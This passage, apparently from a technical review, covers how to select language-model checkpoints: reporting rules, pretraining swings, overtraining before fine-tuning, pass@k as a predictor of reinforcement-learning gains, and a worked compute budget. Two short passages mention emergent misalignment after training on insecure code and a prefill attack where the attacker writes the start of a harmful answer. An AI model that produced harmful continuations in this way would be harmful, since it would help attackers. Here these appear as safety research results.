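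Their main reason was that only step 2,000 passed all four tests on real workloads, but the report gives no results for these tests, so readers can't judge how decisive they were. They also rejected the last checkpoint because it shortened the most important passages more than the next most important ones. This is a weak reason, because their own audit found that the teacher's compressions had a slight tendency to do the same.

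Shi and Chen then reported the released model's detailed scores on the same 100 passages they had used to compare checkpoints. They had set aside 200 passages, so the other 100 could have provided a fresh test. They also tested the released model on 300 separate software problems, which is better evidence of its usefulness. They published the whole comparison and admitted that the numbers did not settle the choice, which gave readers much more to check than a single final score would have.

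A report on a selected checkpoint should contain:

1. The selection rule, which the developer should fix before looking at the scores. It should specify the validation data, the measure, how to break ties, and any behavioural tests with their pass marks.
2. Validation scores for all the candidates, including averaged models and the model before fine-tuning. Readers can then see how close the choice was and how many chances luck had.
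3. Test scores for the last checkpoint and for oracle selection. The first shows whether selection was worth the effort. For the second, the developer should split the target data, as DomainBed does, so that luck does not inflate the oracle's score.
4. Results from several seeds, with the average as well as the best. In their main plot of performance on long inputs, Vasylenko and colleagues showed the best of three runs for each setting, chosen by the same benchmark score that they plotted. They gave the averages separately, and these showed a worse decline without weight decay than the best run did.
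5. Confidence intervals for the differences, based on paired results. Resampling the test questions shows how much the result depends on those questions, but not whether it would hold for other models or training settings. For the gain of 0.71 points over NLL, Chang and colleagues found an interval of 0.40 to 1.02 when they resampled questions and 0.25 to 1.22 when they resampled training configurations.
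6. A final score on a test set that played no part in choosing the checkpoint, the averaging interval or α.

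## Choosing a checkpoint that will be trained further

Developers often train a saved checkpoint further instead of using it as it is. They fine-tune pretrained language models, and many then start reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned checkpoint. The best one to continue from is the one that leads to the best model after the next stage. If N(t) is the model that the next stage produces from the checkpoint saved at step t, the goal is to

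maximise the expected value of A_T(N(t)),

where A_T is target accuracy. It is an expected value because the next stage gives a slightly different model with each random seed.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out that choosing the best model at each stage may not produce the best final model. They pretrained models with several learning-rate schedules, then fine-tuned each one at its own best learning rate. With 8 billion parameters, the model pretrained at a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best decaying-rate model after pretraining, but 1.1 points above the best one after fine-tuning. With 1 billion parameters, the constant-rate model scored 1.7 points below after pretraining and 0.3 points above after fine-tuning. The use of different benchmarks at the two stages may explain part of this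 reversal.

### Sudden changes during pretraining

Wen and colleagues found large differences between neighbouring checkpoints, even though pretraining loss usually falls smoothly. In their tests, a surface pattern suggests one answer and the real task requires another. One prompt lists solved arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern gives the next number in the series, and a model that does the arithmetic gives 8. Other tests swap the labels "positive" and "negative" in the examples, or use true statements that sound false. Most of the tests take little compute, because they need no training and only compare the probabilities of two fixed answers.

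OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81 percent on the sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings occurred in the other tests and in a second family of models. Some of these are less convincing than the swings on the sums. Accuracy on questions about a historical figure whom the model had to identify from clues moved between 20 and 95 percent, but that test has only five questions per person, so one changed answer can move the score by 20 points.

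Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the swings. General noise is unlikely, because accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable across the same checkpoints. The swings also appeared in the probabilities, so they don't come from tiny changes that flip an answer. To check for instability from one batch to the next, they trained a checkpoint for one extra step. Its answers hardly changed, even at a very high learning rate. This doesn't rule out slower changes in the weights, since 20 billion tokens take thousands of steps at usual batch sizes.

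Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings in performance on the sums but did not remove them, so a developer can't assume that an averaged model is unaffected by a bad stretch of training.

The swings also affected fine-tuning. After the same training on insecure code, some OLMo3 checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer. Emergent misalignment experiments that use only one checkpoint of each model could therefore produce different results with another checkpoint from the same pretraining run.

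### Using the cheap tests to choose

To see whether the tests could guide selection, Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one with consistently high scores (after 4.5 trillion training tokens) and one with consistently low scores (after 4.9 trillion). They trained both on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier, high-scoring checkpoint got 36.3 percent and the later one got 29.8 percent.

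They also gave both checkpoints general training that included 1,000 safety examples. The earlier checkpoint then resisted 53 percent of attacks in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue, while the later one resisted 21 percent. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the last pretraining checkpoint and the checkpoint from the next training stage, although the extra training had improved in-distribution performance.

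The result is promising, but it comes from one pretraining run and very few checkpoints. Wen and colleagues added some checkpoints near the original two, and the 4.5-trillion checkpoint still came first. Comparing a high scorer with a low scorer shows that the tests can detect a real difference, but not how well they would rank twenty candidates with middling scores. The GPQA gap is also uncertain. If Wen and colleagues used the main set of 448 questions, the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 3 points.

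The tests also often give conflicting results. Across checkpoints, results with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews, and close to zero between sentiment and topic classification. Results on paraphrased versions of the same reviews were strongly correlated. The choice of tests can therefore determine which checkpoint is chosen, so a developer should use tests that involve a shortcut similar to the one the model is likely to take on the target data.

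### Overtraining before fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a more gradual problem. They fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and for each one chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the fine-tuning task. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on a set of science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

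The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. A model that size has far fewer training tokens per parameter than a much smaller model trained on the same data, so the effect might appear later in training. But this experiment gives no reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint at that size.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoints had both more training and lower learning rates. To separate these two factors, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models. The same amount of noise, or fine-tuning at the same learning rate, did more damage to models that had been pretrained on more tokens.

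Their theory for a two-layer linear network shows how this can outweigh the benefit of more pretraining. The network learns features one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². If noise of variance γ² then disturbs the weights, the feature also adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ)σ,

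so a feature smaller than 2dγ² does more harm than good. Here is an example with 2dγ² = 1.

| Feature learned | Size | Change in loss without noise | Change in loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −16 | −12 |
| Second | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Third | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Without noise, the best checkpoint is the one after the third feature. If noise will follow, it is better to stop after the second.

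A lower learning rate reduces the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's performance on the original kind of text, but a rate that is too low prevents the model from learning the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for the new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened loss on the original kind of text for four of six tasks.

### Learning-rate decay as a cause

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the falling learning rate. As the rate falls, training can settle in sharper regions, where small changes to the weights alter the predictions more. The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained at a constant rate for most of pretraining. The drop in its general ability after fine-tuning grew suddenly at the checkpoints where the rate began to fall.

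Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues trained small models that all ended with a learning rate of zero, so a difference in final rates can't explain why longer pretraining made those models more fragile. Both the length of pretraining and the learning rate schedule may matter.

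This makes the last checkpoint before the learning rate decays a natural candidate. It isn't equivalent to the constant-rate models that Yano and colleagues tested, because those trained for as long as the models whose rate decayed. Regularisation during pretraining can also matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning.

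### Pretraining loss and transfer in chemistry

A falling pretraining loss can help some downstream tasks more than others. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, pretrained models on text descriptions of molecules, then used them to predict properties such as toxicity. In one experiment, they took 17 checkpoints of a model with 4.87 million parameters over four passes through the data and compared them on 36 tasks.

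Pretraining loss fell throughout, even on the molecules from the prediction tasks. Performance after fine-tuning levelled off early in pretraining. With linear probing, performance tended to get worse as pretraining continued, and the average peaked before the end of the first pass through the pretraining data. On 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss tended to do worse with linear probing. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so learning-rate decay can't explain the decline.

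Lower loss usually went with better predictions across models of different sizes, so this is another trend that held across models but failed within a run. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) similarly found that, among 50 language models of equal size, perplexity was a misleading guide to which of two would be better after fine-tuning. New measures from pretraining cut the error rate of these comparisons by more than half.

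Sagawa and Kojima also tried measures of sharpness and of how well the pretraining and task gradients align, but neither predicted the results reliably. Wen and colleagues' measures of a model's internal complexity were similarly unreliable. These measures had average correlations of 0.35 to 0.56 with the low-compute tests, but a random measure reached 0.4 because the method picked whichever layer gave the highest correlation. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidates on a small validation set from the actual task.

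### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

A fine-tuned checkpoint's score can also be a poor guide to its accuracy after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematical solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each model and measured performance on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, accuracy after supervised fine-tuning explained only 43 percent of the variation in final accuracy. Repeating the same examples for more epochs kept raising the score after fine-tuning but often reduced the later gain from reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-4B, some fine-tuned models ended up worse than the original model given the same reinforcement learning, so the original should be one of the candidates.

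Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors. The first is loss on held-out SFT examples. The second is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Suppose checkpoint A always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while checkpoint B solves each in a quarter of its attempts. A has the higher single-attempt accuracy, 50 percent to B's 25, but its pass@64 is also 50 percent, while B's is almost 100. Reinforcement learning needs rewards that differ between answers to the same problem, and A's never do. If B gives 16 answers to a problem, at least one is right about 99 percent of the time, so its rewards usually differ.

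The table gives the rank correlation of each post-SFT measure with final accuracy. In the last two columns, the models had trained on different SFT examples, so their held-out losses are hard to compare.

| Measure after SFT | Llama, varied amount and epochs | Mistral, varied amount and epochs | Llama, varied examples | Mistral, varied examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
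| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss worked well here, even though it often predicts current accuracy poorly. A plausible reason is that loss penalises overconfidence, and an overconfident model produces fewer different answers during reinforcement learning.

These correlations probably overstate how well the measures would rank neighbouring checkpoints. The models came from separate SFT runs with very different amounts of training, and the first two columns cover only about 16 and 10 of them. Each model's final score was also the best from at least four reinforcement-learning runs, with several checkpoints tested in each. All the tests were mathematical, so the study doesn't show whether pass@64 predicts accuracy after a shift to another subject.

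Smaller comparisons within single SFT runs give similar results. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning from epochs 1, 8 and 16 of a 30-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed when it started from epoch 1 or 16, even though epoch 16 had higher single-attempt accuracy than epoch 8. They recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and answer length. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared four checkpoints and found that generalisation after reinforcement learning jumped at about 2,000 SFT steps and peaked at about 3,000, while scores before reinforcement learning improved only moderately. The card game also fits this pattern, since reinforcement learning helped only when it started from a middle range of checkpoints.

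Pass@k should measure complete solutions. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small models able to perform every step could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps made reinforcement learning effective.

### From a shortlist to trial runs

Cheap measures can remove poor candidates, but only the next stage itself shows how a checkpoint responds to it. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

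1. Shortlist by cheap tests. Before fine-tuning, these can be tests that set a shortcut against the real task. Before reinforcement learning, they should include pass@k and held-out loss. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes screening out checkpoints whose answers have become too uniform. The shortlist should include the last checkpoint and, where there is one, a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell.
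2. Run a short version of the next stage from each, with at least two seeds. For fine-tuning, try several learning rates, because the best one can differ between checkpoints.
3. Score the results on shifted validation data, including any ability or safety behaviour that the next stage might damage.
4. Compare the cost of more trials with the gain they are likely to bring.

Very short trials can be misleading. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens. The model with one epoch of SFT began reinforcement learning with a lower reward than models with more SFT, but it learned faster and finished highest. Kang and colleagues also warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best. Trials should run long enough to show whether an early lead is growing or shrinking, and a fine-tuning trial should continue past any initial dip like the one in the maths-reasoning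 runs.

### An example with a compute budget

Suppose a developer has 12 SFT checkpoints and 2,000 GPU-hours. A full reinforcement-learning run uses eight GPUs for five days, or 960 GPU-hours, like the longest run in the study by Kang and colleagues. Trying all 12 checkpoints would take 11,520 GPU-hours. The other GPU-hour figures below are invented.

| Task | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
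| Cheap tests | 12 checkpoints × 10 | 120 |
| Trials of a tenth of the full length | 4 checkpoints × 2 seeds × 96 | 768 |
| Scoring on shifted data | 8 trials × 5 | 40 |
| Full run from the winner | 1 × 960 | 960 |
| Total | | 1,888 |

The trials give these average accuracies on the shifted data, in percent.

| SFT epochs | Before the trial | Halfway | End of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 39 |
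| 3 | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| 5 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| 8 | 37 | 38 | 38 |

The usual rule, even with shifted validation data, would have picked epoch 8, which gained almost nothing from further training. The trials from epoch 5 lead, but those from epoch 2 are only a point behind and improving faster. The developer has 112 GPU-hours left, enough to continue one trial from each of these two for another 48 GPU-hours. If the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length of the run, the winning trial can continue as the full run, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the hours already spent on it.

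Whether the trials are worth 808 GPU-hours, including scoring, depends on how well they predict the final result. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best of k candidates by trial instead of at random gains about

r · σ · m_k,

where r is the correlation between trial and final scores, σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' final scores, and m_k is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For four candidates, m_k is about 1.03. With σ = 2 points and r = 0.6, the expected gain is about 1.2 points. Full runs from all four could gain at most 2.1 points and would need 2,880 GPU-hours beyond the one full run. If the developer could gain 0.5 points by spending the 808 hours on something else, such as longer training, the trials would be the better use of them only if r is above about 0.24.

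A developer can estimate r from earlier projects by recording the score a tenth of the way through every full run. Without such records, it is safer to start with two candidates that differ clearly on tests that need little compute, and to run more trials only if those two respond differently to the next stage of training.
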